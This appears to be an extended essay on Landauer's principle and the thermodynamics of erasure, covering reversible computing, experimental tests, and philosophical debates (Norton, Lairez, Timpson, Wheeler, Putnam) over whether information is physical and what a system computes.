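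At 300 kelvin the bound is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, so resetting a terabyte of random data must release at least about 2 × 10⁻⁸ joules, enough to lift a one-milligram grain of sand by two millimeters. This is the minimum for the best possible computer. Real computers use far more energy, so the bound explains almost none of the heat they release. *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer, 2014) reports that the smallest energies involved in a switching operation at the time were about 1,000 kT, more than 1,400 times the bound. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues, 2025) also reports that practical erasure releases much more heat than the minimum.

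### Computing without erasing

Ordinary logic gates discard information at almost every step. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. If the inputs are random, they have 2 bits of entropy, but the output has only 0.81, because it is 0 three times out of four. The gate loses 1.19 bits, so if nothing else keeps a record of the inputs, it must release at least 3.4 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat at room temperature.

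A larger gate can avoid the loss. In 1961 Landauer described one with three bits, p, q and r, which leaves p and q unchanged and flips r if both are 1. If r starts as 0, it ends up holding the output of an AND gate, and applying the gate again restores r to 0. But Landauer doubted that anyone could build a useful computer this way. It would fill up with intermediate results, and supplying enough blank bits at the start would require the resets that the design was meant to avoid.

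Bennett (1973), in *Logical Reversibility of Computation*, found a way around this. His machine keeps a history of everything it does. When it finishes, it copies the answer into a blank register and runs the computation backwards, which clears the history one step at a time and leaves only the input and the answer. The history can be cleared this way because the machine's earlier states determine all of it, which isn't true of a tape of random data.

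This avoids the bound because each state of the machine has exactly one possible predecessor, so the memory never goes from two states to one. Friction still produces some heat, but Landauer pointed out in 1991 that if the friction is like that of a liquid, the heat per step is proportional to the machine's speed. A slow enough machine could therefore use much less than kT ln 2 per step. Erasing the input at the end would take energy, but the amount depends on the length of the input, not the number of steps. Bennett gives the example of copying DNA into RNA, which he says seems to use chemical reactions that are reversible in practice.

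Using information therefore does not, in general, require a minimum amount of energy. Copying a bit into a blank memory, sending it along a chain of memories and computing with it can each use as little energy as one likes, if done slowly enough. The argument that information is physical because of the energy it requires has to rest on erasure alone.

### Measuring the heat

Physicists had no direct test of this idea for about fifty years, because the heat from erasing one bit is too small to measure with a thermometer. In modern experiments, they track a small particle as forces push it through water, and calculate from its path how much work the forces did and how much heat went into the water.

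Antoine Bérut and colleagues published the first such test in 2012. They used a laser to hold a single microscopic bead in a trap with two wells, one for each value of the bit. *Finite-time Landauer principle* (2020) models the same trap with wells 0.9 micrometers apart and a barrier of 10 kT between them. To erase the bit, Bérut's team altered the trap to drive the bead into one chosen well, whichever well it had started in. *Information and thermodynamics* (2015), a fuller account by Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, reports that the average heat leveled off at the Landauer bound when the erasure was slow. However, the team had limited control over the trap's shape and couldn't erase the bit completely every time, so it corrected its figures for failed erasures.

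Jun and colleagues built a trap without this problem. A camera photographed a fluorescent particle, 200 nanometers wide, in a thin layer of water. Every 10 milliseconds, a computer estimated the particle's position and applied a voltage that pushed it as a real double well would. The two wells were 5 micrometers apart, and a barrier of 13 kT made accidental crossings rare. To erase the bit, the researchers lowered the barrier, tilted the wells toward the right, raised the barrier and removed the tilt. The particle ended up in the right well, whichever well it had started in.

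They also ran a control in which they lowered and raised the barrier without the tilt. The particle could end up on either side, so there were two possible states before and two after. The team repeated both procedures at different speeds and estimated the average work for an infinitely slow cycle:

| Procedure | Average work, in units of kT | Predicted minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure, with tilt | 0.71 ± 0.03 | 0.69 |
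| Control, without tilt | 0.05 ± 0.03 | 0 |

The control rules out the explanation that moving a barrier up and down always uses about this much energy. The extra energy was needed when two possible states became one, and faster erasure needed more. By the team's fitted formula, an erasure lasting about 15 seconds took 2.1 kT on average, three times the minimum. Some of Jun's individual cycles took less work than the minimum, which is consistent with the principle because the minimum applies to the average. *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure* (2026) also examines how the work depends on duration, for a memory with so little friction that its moving part oscillates.

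The figures include only the work that the trap did on the particle, not the energy used by the computer, the camera and the lighting. During a 15-second cycle, the 5-milliwatt laser that lit the particle gave off more than 10¹⁹ times the energy that the experiment was designed to detect. Leaving these out is a reasonable way to isolate one contribution, but it means that nobody has run a complete memory at the Landauer bound.

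The statistician Cosma Shalizi raised a different doubt, about the 2012 experiment, in his notebook entry *Landauer's Principle* (2016). He saw a large gap between failing to use less energy with one apparatus and showing that no apparatus could use less, though he added that he should read the paper carefully before condemning it. The control in the later experiment narrows this gap, because it shows that the apparatus could use less energy when it erased nothing. But the claim about every possible apparatus still rests on the second law.

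*Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes an experiment in which researchers moved electric charge through a resistor. When they didn't erase known information, they could lose far less energy than kT ln 2, as Bennett's account of reversible computing predicts. *Single-atom demonstration of quantum Landauer principle* (2018) reports a test with one ultracold trapped ion, which found that the principle still holds at the quantum level after some modification.

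A more recent experiment extends the idea to many atoms at once. Aimet, Tajik and colleagues (2024), in *Experimentally probing Landauer's principle in the quantum many-body regime*, used two parallel clouds of ultracold rubidium, each 49 micrometers long, between which atoms could pass by quantum tunneling. They raised a barrier within about 2 milliseconds to separate the clouds and followed what happened for up to 65 milliseconds. To take a reading, they released the clouds and photographed the interference pattern as they spread into each other. They then treated one stretch of the clouds as the system and the rest as its environment, and checked the equation

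ΔE/kT + ΔS = ΔI + ΔD

Here ΔE is the energy the environment gains, ΔS is the change in the system's entropy, measured in units of k, and ΔI is the change in the mutual information between the system and the environment. ΔD is the change in how far the environment is from thermal equilibrium. If the environment starts in equilibrium and has no correlations with the system, the right side can't be negative. Resetting a random bit makes ΔS equal to −ln 2, so the environment must gain at least kT ln 2, which is Landauer's bound.

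The measurements agreed with the theory, and the growth in mutual information made the largest contribution. But the researchers did not erase a bit. The entropy of their system rose, whereas erasure would have lowered it, and little energy was exchanged. Their result supports the general relation between entropy, energy and correlation in a complicated quantum system, but the bead experiments are still more direct evidence of how much energy erasure takes.

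### What "information is physical" could mean

Landauer titled his 1991 article "Information is Physical". In a 1996 passage that Devereux (2006) quotes in *Physical Information*, he wrote that information is "always tied to a physical representation", such as an engraving on a stone tablet, a hole in a punched card or the spin of a particle. One can extend this into an argument that information doesn't need an interpreter. Resetting the memory that holds the dead-language letter would release heat even though nobody can read the letter. On this argument, the memory must therefore contain something physical that outlasted the letter's last reader, and this is information.

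Someone who agrees with Searle could answer that burning a banknote also releases heat whether or not anyone accepts it as money, and that this doesn't make money independent of people. The comparison isn't quite fair to Landauer, because the heat from the banknote depends on the chemistry of paper, whereas the minimum heat from erasing a random bit is the same for a bead, a magnet or a transistor. That minimum depends only on the temperature and the probabilities of the memory's states, which are also the inputs to Shannon's formula.

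The energy needed to erase information makes it harder to say that syntactic information depends entirely on the observer. It doesn't show the same for meaning, because Landauer's derivation doesn't depend on what a 0 or a 1 stands for. Landauer wrote in 1961 that his argument didn't necessarily depend on any connection between entropy and information, since it only compares how many physical states are available before and after a bit is reset. Someone who thinks information needs a mind can accept the derivation and say that the reset erases a physical difference, which becomes information only when someone interprets it.

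The slogan could mean at least three things: that information always has a physical carrier, that information is subject to physical limits, or that the world is made of information. In *Is “information is physical” contentful?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposes that, to have content, such a claim should depend on something physicists have discovered. He complains that people could have had much the same debates about the usual readings in a world with completely different laws of physics.

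The claim that every piece of information has a carrier fails this test. Aaronson calls it a tautology that a song or a program must have some physical form to exist in the physical world. The claim becomes controversial only if one adds that information without a carrier is meaningless. His example is the first prime number above 10^(10^125), which has too many digits to fit in the observable universe, according to current cosmology. He argues that the prime would not suddenly come into existence if cosmologists revised their figures next week.

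Landauer leaned toward the stricter version. He pointed out that nobody can calculate π to unlimited precision because the universe has a limited number of parts, and he suggested that the laws of physics should use only operations that someone could actually carry out. Neither version removes the need for an interpreter, and Horgan accepted the milder one while insisting that information needs a conscious observer.

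The claim that information obeys physical limits passes the test. Landauer's bound depends on the fact that the microscopic laws of physics never turn two different states of the whole world into one. When a memory goes from two possible states to one, the difference between them must therefore be preserved elsewhere, usually in the motion of nearby atoms. If the laws let two states merge without a trace, a memory could be erased without using energy.

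Aaronson's own examples come from other parts of physics. When physicists fire photons one at a time at a screen with two slits, light and dark bands build up behind it, but only if nothing else in the universe contains a record of which slit each photon went through. Physics also limits how much information a region can store, because anything that varies across space must carry energy, energy bends spacetime, and too much energy in one region forms a black hole. Except in some unusual cases, the limit is about 10⁶⁹ bits per square meter of the surface around the region. Aaronson concludes that information in the physical world always has some measurable effect.

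For the dispute about interpreters, the double-slit experiment is a better example than the heat of erasure. A record of the photon's path destroys the interference bands even if the record is a billion light-years away and nobody ever reads it. The correlation makes a physical difference whether or not anyone knows about it. This supports the claim, which Dretske also made, that correlations are part of the world, but it doesn't give the record a meaning.

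Aaronson is more critical of the claim that the world is made of information. He uses "information" to mean whatever picks out one possibility from a set. Any laws that allow some arrangements of matter and exclude others are therefore about information, and he asks what a universe would have to do not to be informational in this sense. Konrad Zuse, a computer pioneer, and Edward Fredkin proposed a more definite version, in which the universe is a computer and a passing particle is a group of bits moving through it. This version doesn't need observers, but the fact that erasing information takes energy is not evidence for it, because a memory can obey the second law without being made of bits. Landauer himself did not go as far as Zuse and Fredkin.

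### Questions and answers in "it from bit"

People who say that the world is made of information often cite Wheeler's phrase "it from bit". In *Information, Physics, Quantum*, Wheeler (1989) wrote that all physical things are "information-theoretic in origin", but in his account a bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that someone asks using a piece of equipment.

In Wheeler's simplest example, a physicist asks whether a light detector clicked during a certain second, and if it did, she says that a photon caused the click. Wheeler thought that saying the photon existed on its way to the detector was only an inflated way of describing the recorded click. He applied the same reasoning to light that left a quasar billions of years ago and could have passed a galaxy on either side or by both routes. In his view, nobody can say which until astronomers have set up their telescope and registered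 the light. When another physicist asked whether he meant that observers influence what they observe, he replied that they don't change the past, but that by choosing a question they decide which feature of the object they have the right to make a clear statement about.

Wheeler saw that this raised the problem of "whose information" the world consists of. He answered with a loop in which physics gives rise to observers, observers give rise to information and information gives rise to physics. He called these observers "observer-participants", people who operate an observing device and take part in making meaning. He thought meaning comes from all the evidence available to those who communicate. Suppose an investigator photographs the track that a cosmic ray left in a rock a billion years ago, and an asteroid then destroys her, the rock and the photographs before she can tell anyone. Wheeler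 held that the track has so far contributed nothing to meaning. Dretske would say that it carried information about the cosmic ray all along.

There have been far too few observers to answer all the questions this view requires. Wheeler estimated that the universe needs about 8 × 10⁸⁸ bits, and hoped that observers over billions of years to come would supply them. He offered no derivation of the laws of physics to support this prediction in the meantime.

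"It from bit" therefore does not support the idea that information exists without anyone to ask for it or register it. Wheeler and his critic Horgan differ mainly over who or what can ask. Horgan requires a conscious observer, while Wheeler set consciousness aside, noting that computers were already blurring the line between the conscious and the unconscious and that people might someday have to broaden what they mean by "who". He wondered whether an ant's questions to its surroundings would also count, once people had learned to communicate with it.

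## The view that the energy cost is not a cost of information

Some critics accept that resetting a memory releases heat but deny, for different reasons, that this heat is an energy cost of information. The philosopher of physics John Norton thinks that information has no role in the physics of heat. The physicist Didier Lairez thinks it does have a role, but that Landauer confused information with the objects that store it. The philosopher Christopher Timpson argues that "information" doesn't name any physical stuff, however much heat a memory gives off.

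### Moving molecules and stored bits

One reason for linking information to heat is that Gibbs's entropy formula looks like Shannon's. Norton (2026) replies in *Claims that information is fundamental are mistaken* that a p log p expression only measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. Many sciences also use means and variances, but this doesn't connect those sciences to each other. Whether two uses of the formula are related depends on what the probabilities mean in each.

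In a gas at a steady temperature, probabilities describe movement. A single molecule in a box keeps crossing from side to side, and a probability of ½ for the left half means that it spends half its time there. The gas exerts pressure and exchanges heat because of this movement. In a memory, a partition traps the molecule on one side, say the left for 0 and the right for 1. The molecule must stay there for the memory to work, so a probability of ½ for each side expresses only someone's ignorance of where it is. Norton calls the gas's probabilities dynamic and the memory's static, and argues that only dynamic ones yield a thermodynamic entropy.

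Alicki (2014), in *Breaking information-thermodynamics link*, makes a similar point with two real molecules. Ammonia flips between its two forms in about 10⁻¹⁰ seconds, while the left-handed and right-handed forms of alanine, an amino acid, are extremely stable. If both forms are equally likely, the formula gives k ln 2 for either substance. Alicki argues that for ammonia this is ordinary thermodynamic entropy, but that ammonia flips too quickly to store a bit. Alanine can store one, but in his view its k ln 2 measures only someone's ignorance of which form the molecule has.

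Norton (2025), in *Too Good to be True*, which the journal Philosophy of Science accepted in 2026, turns the distinction into a calculation. It uses phase space, an abstract space in which each point specifies the position and momentum of every particle. Let V₀ be the volume of phase space open to the memory and its surroundings when the memory holds 0, and V₁ the volume when it holds 1. By Liouville's theorem, the laws of mechanics preserve such volumes, so a reset that takes both to one final state needs a volume of at least V₀ + V₁. Since entropy is k ln V, the average increase is

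ΔS ≥ −k [ p₀ ln( V₀/(V₀+V₁) ) + p₁ ln( V₁/(V₀+V₁) ) ]

where p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities that the memory held 0 or 1. If the two volumes are equal, the result is k ln 2 whatever p₀ and p₁ are. For a memory that holds 0 nine times in ten, the information entropy is 0.47 bits, which corresponds to 0.33k, but Norton's minimum is still 0.69k. He adds that every erasure procedure in the literature for such a memory costs k ln 2, because each one lets the molecule spread over both halves of the box before pushing it into one. In his view, the spreading is what creates the entropy.

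A small change to the procedure seems to reduce the work required. Before removing the partition, the operator slides it slowly until the 0 side fills nine-tenths of the box. A molecule on the 0 side does 0.59kT of work as that side expands, while compressing a molecule on the 1 side takes 1.61kT. The operator then removes the partition and slowly pushes the molecule into the half that stands for 0, which takes 0.69kT. If nine in ten of the stored bits are 0, the average net work is 0.33kT per bit stored, which is what Landauer's defenders would expect for 0.47 bits of information.

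Norton could object that the procedure relies on slow, nearly reversible steps, which he thinks are impossible for single molecules. The procedure also leaves 2.30kT of heat in the surroundings if the memory held a 1, but only 0.11kT if it held a 0. *The Simply Uninformed Thermodynamics of Erasure* (Norton 2025) distinguishes weak erasure, in which the final state of the environment depends on what the memory held, from strong erasure, in which it doesn't. In his phase-space analysis, only strong erasure has a minimum energy cost, and this procedure appears to be weak. We therefore need to know which steps are physically possible before the difference between static and dynamic probabilities can settle the question.

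Kastner and Schlatter (2023), in *Entropy cost of "Erasure" in Physically Irreversible Processes*, go further and argue that resetting an unknown bit involves no compression. They say that the bit has a definite value even if nobody knows it, and that "the physics is not about us". On their account, a piston coming in from the right meets nothing if the molecule is already on the left, and otherwise only moves it from one half of the box to the other. But the piston can't push the molecule across until someone removes the partition, and the molecule then spreads through the whole box wherever it started, so the piston must compress it. This supports Norton's explanation of the heat better than theirs, since the molecule spreads whether or not anyone knows where it was.

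### Demons without memories

Norton also thinks information is unnecessary for explaining why Maxwell's demon fails. Szilard's followers say the demon must create entropy when it learns something, and Landauer's say it must do so when it forgets. But Smoluchowski's trapdoor doesn't obviously learn or forget anything. Neither does a device Richard Feynman discussed, a toothed wheel with a catch that is supposed to let random collisions turn it in only one direction.

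Liouville's theorem applies to all these devices. The demon, the gas and the surroundings can be treated as one closed system, whose entropy is k times the logarithm of the phase-space volume open to it. No mechanical process can shrink that volume, so no demon can lower the entropy. One could call the volume "missing information", but Norton regards this as a label that adds nothing to the proof.

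Landauer's defenders rely on the same fact when they argue that a reset can't merge two states without leaving a trace. Norton would agree, and in 1998 he and John Earman made this one half of a dilemma. If we assume that the demon obeys the second law, the law already guarantees that the demon fails, and talk of information only illustrates how. Otherwise, we need a new principle connecting information with entropy, and they argued that nobody had given independent reasons to accept one.

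Bennett chose the first option. He defended Landauer's principle as useful for teaching, since it keeps students from thinking that every act of information processing must dissipate about kT of energy. Bub (2002), in *Maxwell’s Demon and the Thermodynamics of Computation*, rejected Earman and Norton's criticism and argued that destroying information produces a minimum amount of entropy, though acquiring it does not. The dilemma is strong against the claim that Landauer found a new law of nature, but weaker against the claim that his principle correctly applies an old law to memories, because a consequence of the second law can be true and useful without being fundamental.

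### The cost of finishing a step

Norton considers thermal fluctuations a more serious problem for Landauer's followers. A piston light enough to respond to one molecule has its own thermal jitter, which can undo whatever has just happened. To make a step finish reliably, something must drive it forward, and this creates entropy. Norton calculates the amount from a formula of Boltzmann's:

ΔS = k ln( P_fin / P_init )

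Here P_fin is the probability that the step ends in its intended final state, and P_init is the probability that a fluctuation returns it to its initial state. For the odds of completion to be 20 to 1, the step must create k ln 20, or about 3k, of entropy. Landauer's bound for one random bit is k ln 2, or about 0.69k, and creating only that much entropy would make the odds 2 to 1. Making a single step fairly reliable therefore requires creating more than four times as much entropy as the bound.

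Szilard's engine needs many steps, and five steps with 20 to 1 odds of success would create about 15k of entropy. If the steps succeeded or failed independently, all five would succeed only 78% of the time. Raising this to 95% would require odds of about 97 to 1 at each step and would create about 23k of entropy in total.

During the expansion, for example, the gas should take in 0.69kT of heat, but the energy of a single molecule averages 1.5kT and fluctuates with a standard deviation of 1.2kT as the molecule exchanges energy with the walls. Heat is sure to flow in only if the surroundings are kept warmer than the gas, and heat flowing across a temperature difference creates entropy.

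On this argument, the energy required depends on the number of steps and how reliable they must be. Copying a bit would require as much energy as erasing one if it took as many steps, so erasure would not have the special status that Landauer and Bennett gave it. The requirement would hardly affect large machines. A drop of 25kT in free energy makes the odds about 70 billion to 1 in favor of a step completing, and *No-Go Result for the Thermodynamics of Computation*, a web page on Norton's argument, compares 25kT to the mean energy of ten oxygen atoms.

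Bennett described an imaginary computer that seems to avoid these costs. Thermal jostling moves it back and forth along a single chain of states until it happens to fall into an energy trap at the end. Norton compares this wandering to a gas expanding into an empty space, a standard example of an irreversible process. The gas's entropy rises even if it releases no heat. Norton thinks Bennett's mistake was to track energy instead of entropy.

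### Whether anyone has proved Landauer's principle

In 2007, Ladyman, Presnell, Short and Groisman published a proof of Landauer's principle based on the second law. They imagined a cycle like that of Szilard's engine. A separate memory records the molecule's position and controls a slow expansion of the gas, which takes in kT ln 2 of heat. Any procedure for resetting the memory can then be used to complete the cycle. If the reset released less heat on average than the gas took in, the cycle would reliably turn heat into work, which the second law forbids.

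Norton objected that operations like these would also allow erasure without using energy. One could remove the partition, put it back and check where the molecule was, then repeat until it was on the left. Ladyman and Robertson (2014), in *Going Round in Circles*, answer that some part of the machine has to register the result of each check and control what happens next, so the calculation must include resetting that part. Norton (2013), in *Author's Reply to Landauer Defended*, had already dismissed an earlier version of this answer. He wrote that his procedure combines steps the proof allows, so it doesn't matter whether the whole procedure meets their definition of a "controlled operation". But a machine can't act on a molecule's position unless some part of it responds to that position, so the calculation still has to account for that part.

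The proof still assumes that one molecule can expand almost reversibly, which Norton denies in his fluctuation argument. Ladyman and Robertson object that something, such as a moving piston, drives a computer from one stage to the next, so it doesn't wait for fluctuations to carry it there. The same piston can compress a gas or let it expand through the same intermediate states, so the probabilities of those states can't determine which happens. They also point out that Norton's argument doesn't depend on the system being small. It would therefore rule out perfectly reversible processes in steam engines too, contrary to standard thermodynamics. Norton accepts this consequence, since the entropy involved would be too small to notice. Ladyman and Robertson grant that he may be right about molecular processes, but say he hasn't proved it.

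Myrvold (2020), in *Shakin’ All Over*, gave a proof that allows for fluctuations and doesn't assume that any process is reversible. It concerns a memory in contact with heat baths, while outside controls move walls or vary fields on a fixed schedule. A procedure that takes both 0 and 1 to the same final state must also take a random mixture of them there. The average heat for the mixture is simply the average of the heats for 0 and 1. But an equal mixture of two distinguishable states has k ln 2 more entropy than the states have on average, so the procedure can't be as efficient for both as a separate procedure could be for each. If d₀ and d₁ are the dissipations, meaning the entropy costs that no return process could recover, then

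e^(−d₀/k) + e^(−d₁/k) ≤ 1

If resetting a 0 and resetting a 1 dissipate the same amount, each must dissipate at least k ln 2. The amounts can differ, but a reset that dissipates only 0.1k for a 0 must dissipate at least 2.35k for a 1.

These are averages over many runs, and the heat in a single run may be very different. Myrvold borrows Szilard's comparison of nature to a casino, where a gambler sometimes wins but no system guarantees a profit. He also argues that changes made slowly enough can, on average, come as close to reversible as one likes. In his example, an electric field replaces the piston and gradually pushes a charged particle toward one end of a box. The example works even if the field fluctuates.

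Myrvold and Norton (2023) compared their earlier results in *On Norton’s “…Shook…” and Myrvold’s “Shakin’…”* and concluded that they are compatible. Myrvold counts the entropy created in the memory and the heat baths. Norton also counts the entropy created by whatever moves the walls or varies the field, since that machinery has to overcome fluctuations too. A reset could therefore create a minimum of 0.69k of entropy in merging two states, and much more in running the machinery.

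Given the usual assumptions of statistical mechanics, Landauer's principle is a theorem about the memory and the heat baths. It doesn't give the least entropy that a complete molecular device would create. One of the assumptions used in such proofs, that the memory and the heat bath start out uncorrelated, is also open to question. Alicki objects that a tiny departure from this starting point can change the total entropy by an amount proportional to the number of particles in the bath, which could far exceed k ln 2. Myrvold would answer that in a large and noisy bath such correlations have no effect on what the memory does next.

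### Lairez on information and data

Lairez thinks that information does have an energy cost, but that Landauer explained it wrongly. *Disentangling Brillouin’s negentropy law of information and Landauer’s law on data erasure* (Lairez, 2025) separates information, which concerns what an observer knows, from data, which are physical objects such as the cells of a memory. If someone copies the dead-language letter into a second memory, there are twice as many data but no more information. Erasing one of the memories then destroys data, but the information is lost only when no copy remains anywhere.

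Lairez uses such copies to argue against physicists who have proposed that a stored bit of information has mass. If they were right, erasing the first of two copies shouldn't change any mass, because no information would be destroyed, but erasing the second should. Yet the two memories may be identical and unconnected, so nothing in the second could account for the difference.

He prefers a law that Brillouin stated in the 1950s, which he presents as a deduction from three premises:

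1. Lowering a system's entropy takes at least as much work as the temperature multiplied by the decrease (Clausius).
2. The entropy depends on the probabilities of the system's microscopic states (Gibbs).
3. The same formula measures an observer's uncertainty about which state the system is in (Shannon).

Acquiring one bit of information therefore takes at least kT ln 2 of work, but the law doesn't fix when the observer must do that work. Lairez compares this to lifting a weight, where the gain in potential energy depends on the change in height and not on the route.

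Landauer attributed the cost to logically irreversible operations, which he held are also thermodynamically irreversible. Lairez objects that logical irreversibility concerns the difference between two states, while thermodynamic irreversibility concerns the path between them. When someone removes the partition from a one-molecule memory, the step is irreversible if she knew which side the molecule was on, because she has wasted a chance to get work from it. If she didn't know, she can put the partition back and be exactly where she was before.

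Lairez's point about copies is correct, but Landauer's defenders already allow for it. The usual derivation assumes that nothing else holds a copy of the bit, and Ladyman and Robertson treat clearing a memory with the help of a copy as a different, reversible operation. The objection therefore counts more against the slogan "information is physical" than against Landauer's bound.

Lairez's deduction is also less secure than he suggests. Clausius's rule applies to physical changes such as squeezing a gas into half its volume, and learning which half a molecule is in doesn't squeeze anything. To apply the rule to learning, he has to equate the observer's uncertainty with the gas's thermodynamic entropy. Norton denies that the shared formula justifies this, so he and Lairez can't both be right, although both reject Landauer's account. Bennett's reversible measurements are also a problem for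 Lairez unless he counts the energy needed to restore the observer's memory. If that energy is included, Brillouin's law and Landauer's give the same total for a full cycle of Szilard's engine, as Lairez acknowledges.

### Timpson's argument from grammar

Timpson (2004), in *Quantum Information Theory and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics*, took his approach from the philosopher J. L. Austin. Austin thought it unhelpful to ask what sort of thing truth is, because "truth" is an abstract noun. He recommended looking at how people use the word "true" instead. Timpson says the same of "information", on the grounds that abstract nouns don't name things located in space and time.

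Timpson distinguishes the amount of information from a piece of it. The amount is a property of a source, measured by how far one can compress its messages. A piece of information is a type, in the way that "flood" is one word however many times it appears on a page. Each appearance is a token. On this account, the letter's row of 1,000 digits is a type, and the memory and its duplicate each contain a token of it. Resetting the memory destroys a token and releases heat, but the type has no location or temperature. He therefore thinks that people who say "information is physical" are either confusing types with tokens or making the trivial point that a physically defined quantity is physical.

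In *The Grammar of Teleportation*, Timpson applies this to an experiment in which physicists transfer the quantum state of one particle to another without sending the particle itself. He argues that the puzzle of how the information gets across comes largely from treating "information", an abstract noun, as the name of a thing that must travel. Manzotti (2025), in *A Deflationary Account of Information in Terms of Probability*, also argues that information is an abstract object and not a kind of stuff.

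Lombardi, Fortin and López, in *Deflating the deflationary view of information*, reply that Shannon's theory contains no such "pieces". Communication succeeds when the receiver's state shows which message the source selected, and this doesn't require another token of the same type. The source might be a die and the receiver a panel of lights, with a different light for each face. A light and a face of a die are tokens of the same type only if the idea of a type is so loose that any two things could share one. Several lights could even stand for the same face, and the panel would still show the result of every throw.

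Lombardi and her colleagues also doubt that grammar can show what is physical. Physicists first thought of waves as disturbances in some material, but later accepted electromagnetic waves, which need no material. Energy began as a way of calculating what a system could do, and physicists now treat it as something that can be stored, converted and transferred. Lombardi's group thinks the concept of information may be changing in the same way. They don't insist on this reading, because they regard Shannon's formulas as pure mathematics that some fields can interpret in terms of knowledge and others in terms of physical signals.

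They are right that the grammar of a noun can't settle a question in physics. But the example of energy shows only that a concept can come to count as physical. Energy did so largely through a conservation law, which lets physicists predict how much a falling weight will warm a tank of water. Landauer's bound is the closest thing information has to such a law, so their criticism depends on the physics that Norton disputes.

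### What the experiments can decide

Jun and colleagues' feedback trap used 0.71kT of work for a very slow erasure, and each side of the dispute can explain that number. Landauer's defenders attribute it to two possible states becoming one. Norton attributes it to the particle spreading over both wells before the trap drives it into one of them, and Lairez attributes it to the work of compressing the particle again. Lairez says that all the experiments he knows of used this procedure and therefore tested only the second law. To test what was new in Landauer's claim, researchers would have to look for a method that uses less work and fail to find one. In *Eaters of the lotus* (2005), Norton had likewise argued that nobody had shown the initial expansion to be necessary.

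The control run, in which the team raised and lowered the barrier without erasing anything, is more relevant to fluctuations. It took about 0.05kT of work on the particle, far below the 3kT that Norton's calculation gives for one reliable step. This doesn't count against Norton, because his figure covers everything involved, including the equipment that produced the voltages, and the experimenters did not include that equipment in theirs.

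Alicki made the same complaint about Bérut's experiment and tried to estimate the missing work. In his model of a switch, at ordinary temperatures, a reset takes at least

W = kT ln(1/ε)

where ε is the probability of mistaking one position of the switch for the other. Bérut's team reported a success rate of up to 96%, and an ε of 0.04 gives 3.2kT. An error rate of one in a million would require about 14kT. Stability raises the cost too, and Alicki remarks that engraving a stone tablet takes more effort than writing on paper. His formula depends on a particular model, but it explains why the machinery around a memory could use several times the Landauer bound even when the work on the particle matches it.

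Alicki raised a similar objection to a 2010 experiment in which researchers reported converting information into energy. A tiny particle jiggled on a potential shaped like a spiral staircase. Whenever a camera showed that it had happened to jump up a step, the researchers used an electric field to block its way back down. They assumed that placing the block could take negligible energy. Alicki puts it at several kT, which would be enough to explain the climb without any contribution from information.

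Other measurements could distinguish between some of these views. If erasing a memory that holds 0 nine times in ten took about 0.33kT of energy on average, that would count against Norton's claim that erasure procedures always create 0.69k of entropy, at least for weak erasure. A method that reset random bits using less than 0.69kT each, and left no record of them anywhere, would refute Landauer. Testing Norton's figure of 3k per step would require measuring the entropy created by a complete molecular machine, including whatever drives it.

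### From heat to minds

If these critics are right, the heat released when a memory is reset is not evidence that information exists without observers. The heat would come from letting molecules spread, compressing them and holding barriers in place. These processes could happen even if nothing counted as information until somebody interpreted it.

It doesn't follow that information needs a mind. Norton says that the probabilities assigned to a stored bit express ignorance, but the letter and its duplicate would still match if nobody were ignorant of anything. Timpson's types are abstract, but so is the sequence of a gene, and cells were making new tokens of such sequences long before anyone could read them. Lairez comes closest to Searle in holding that information is meaningless without an observer. But he also holds that energy depends on the observer, because physicists decide by convention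 what counts as a form of it, so on his view information needs an observer in much the same way as the energy of a falling rock does.

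## Whether physics alone settles what a system encodes or computes

Resetting the memory that holds the dead-language letter may release heat, but the heat doesn't show which of its voltages are 0s and which are 1s. Philosophers have mostly debated this problem about computers, asking what makes it true that a machine is running one program and not another. A common answer is that the machine's physical changes match the program's steps under some implementation mapping, a rule that assigns symbols or computational states to physical states. But anyone can invent such rules, and a great many are possible.

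### A rock, a wall and a melody

In 1988 the American philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary object runs every program of a simple kind. His proof concerns finite automata, machines that have a fixed set of states and a rule for which state follows which. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the argument for a rock and an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B:

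1. Radiation and gravity from the rock's surroundings keep changing it slightly, so it is never in exactly the same physical state twice.
2. Take the seven minutes from 12:00 to 12:07. Call the range of states that the rock passes through in the first minute s₁, in the second minute s₂, and so on up to s₇.
3. Count s₁, s₃, s₅ and s₇ as A, and s₂, s₄ and s₆ as B.
4. The rock has then gone through the sequence ABABABA, just as the automaton would.

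The same method works for any other sequence. Putnam used it to argue against the theory that having a mind means running the right program, since on that theory a rock would have a mind too.

Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same structure as the program. If the wall was big enough, he added, it was also running every other program, including any that the brain runs.

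Lerchner gives the example of a device that steps through a series of stable voltages. Electrodynamics determines each step, but he argues that the series could equally be read as a melody, the same melody backwards, a list of stock prices or, with a different set of symbols, noise.

Some readings are harder to get than others. The symphony opens with three Gs and an E flat, which the device might represent by three equal voltages and a lower one. A fixed table can turn these voltages into a share that trades three times at $50 and then at $46. But no fixed table can turn them into the melody backwards, which is an E flat followed by three Gs. That requires reading the steps in reverse order or letting the same voltage stand for different notes at different moments. So if the rules for reading must stay the same, the physics excludes some readings.

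### States that did not occur

Putnam's mapping has a similar weakness, because it matches only what the rock happened to do in one run, which is much easier than matching the whole automaton. Chalmers requires a mapping to hold for states that did not occur as well. A system runs an automaton only if it would make the right transition from every state, however it got there. If the rock's surroundings had been slightly different at 12:03, it might have gone into a state that the mapping doesn't cover. An automaton can also have rules that it doesn't use in a particular run, such as "go from C to D", and nothing in the rock corresponds to these.

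*How is there a Physics of Information?* (Maroney and Timpson, 2017) illustrates the requirement with an example from the philosopher James Ladyman. A man claims to have a very fast adding machine. He shows a visitor a room full of boxes, each labeled with two numbers. When the visitor names two numbers, the man finds the matching box and presses its button, and the sum lights up. But each box may contain only a lamp behind a printed answer, whereas a device that adds would also have given the correct answer for other numbers.

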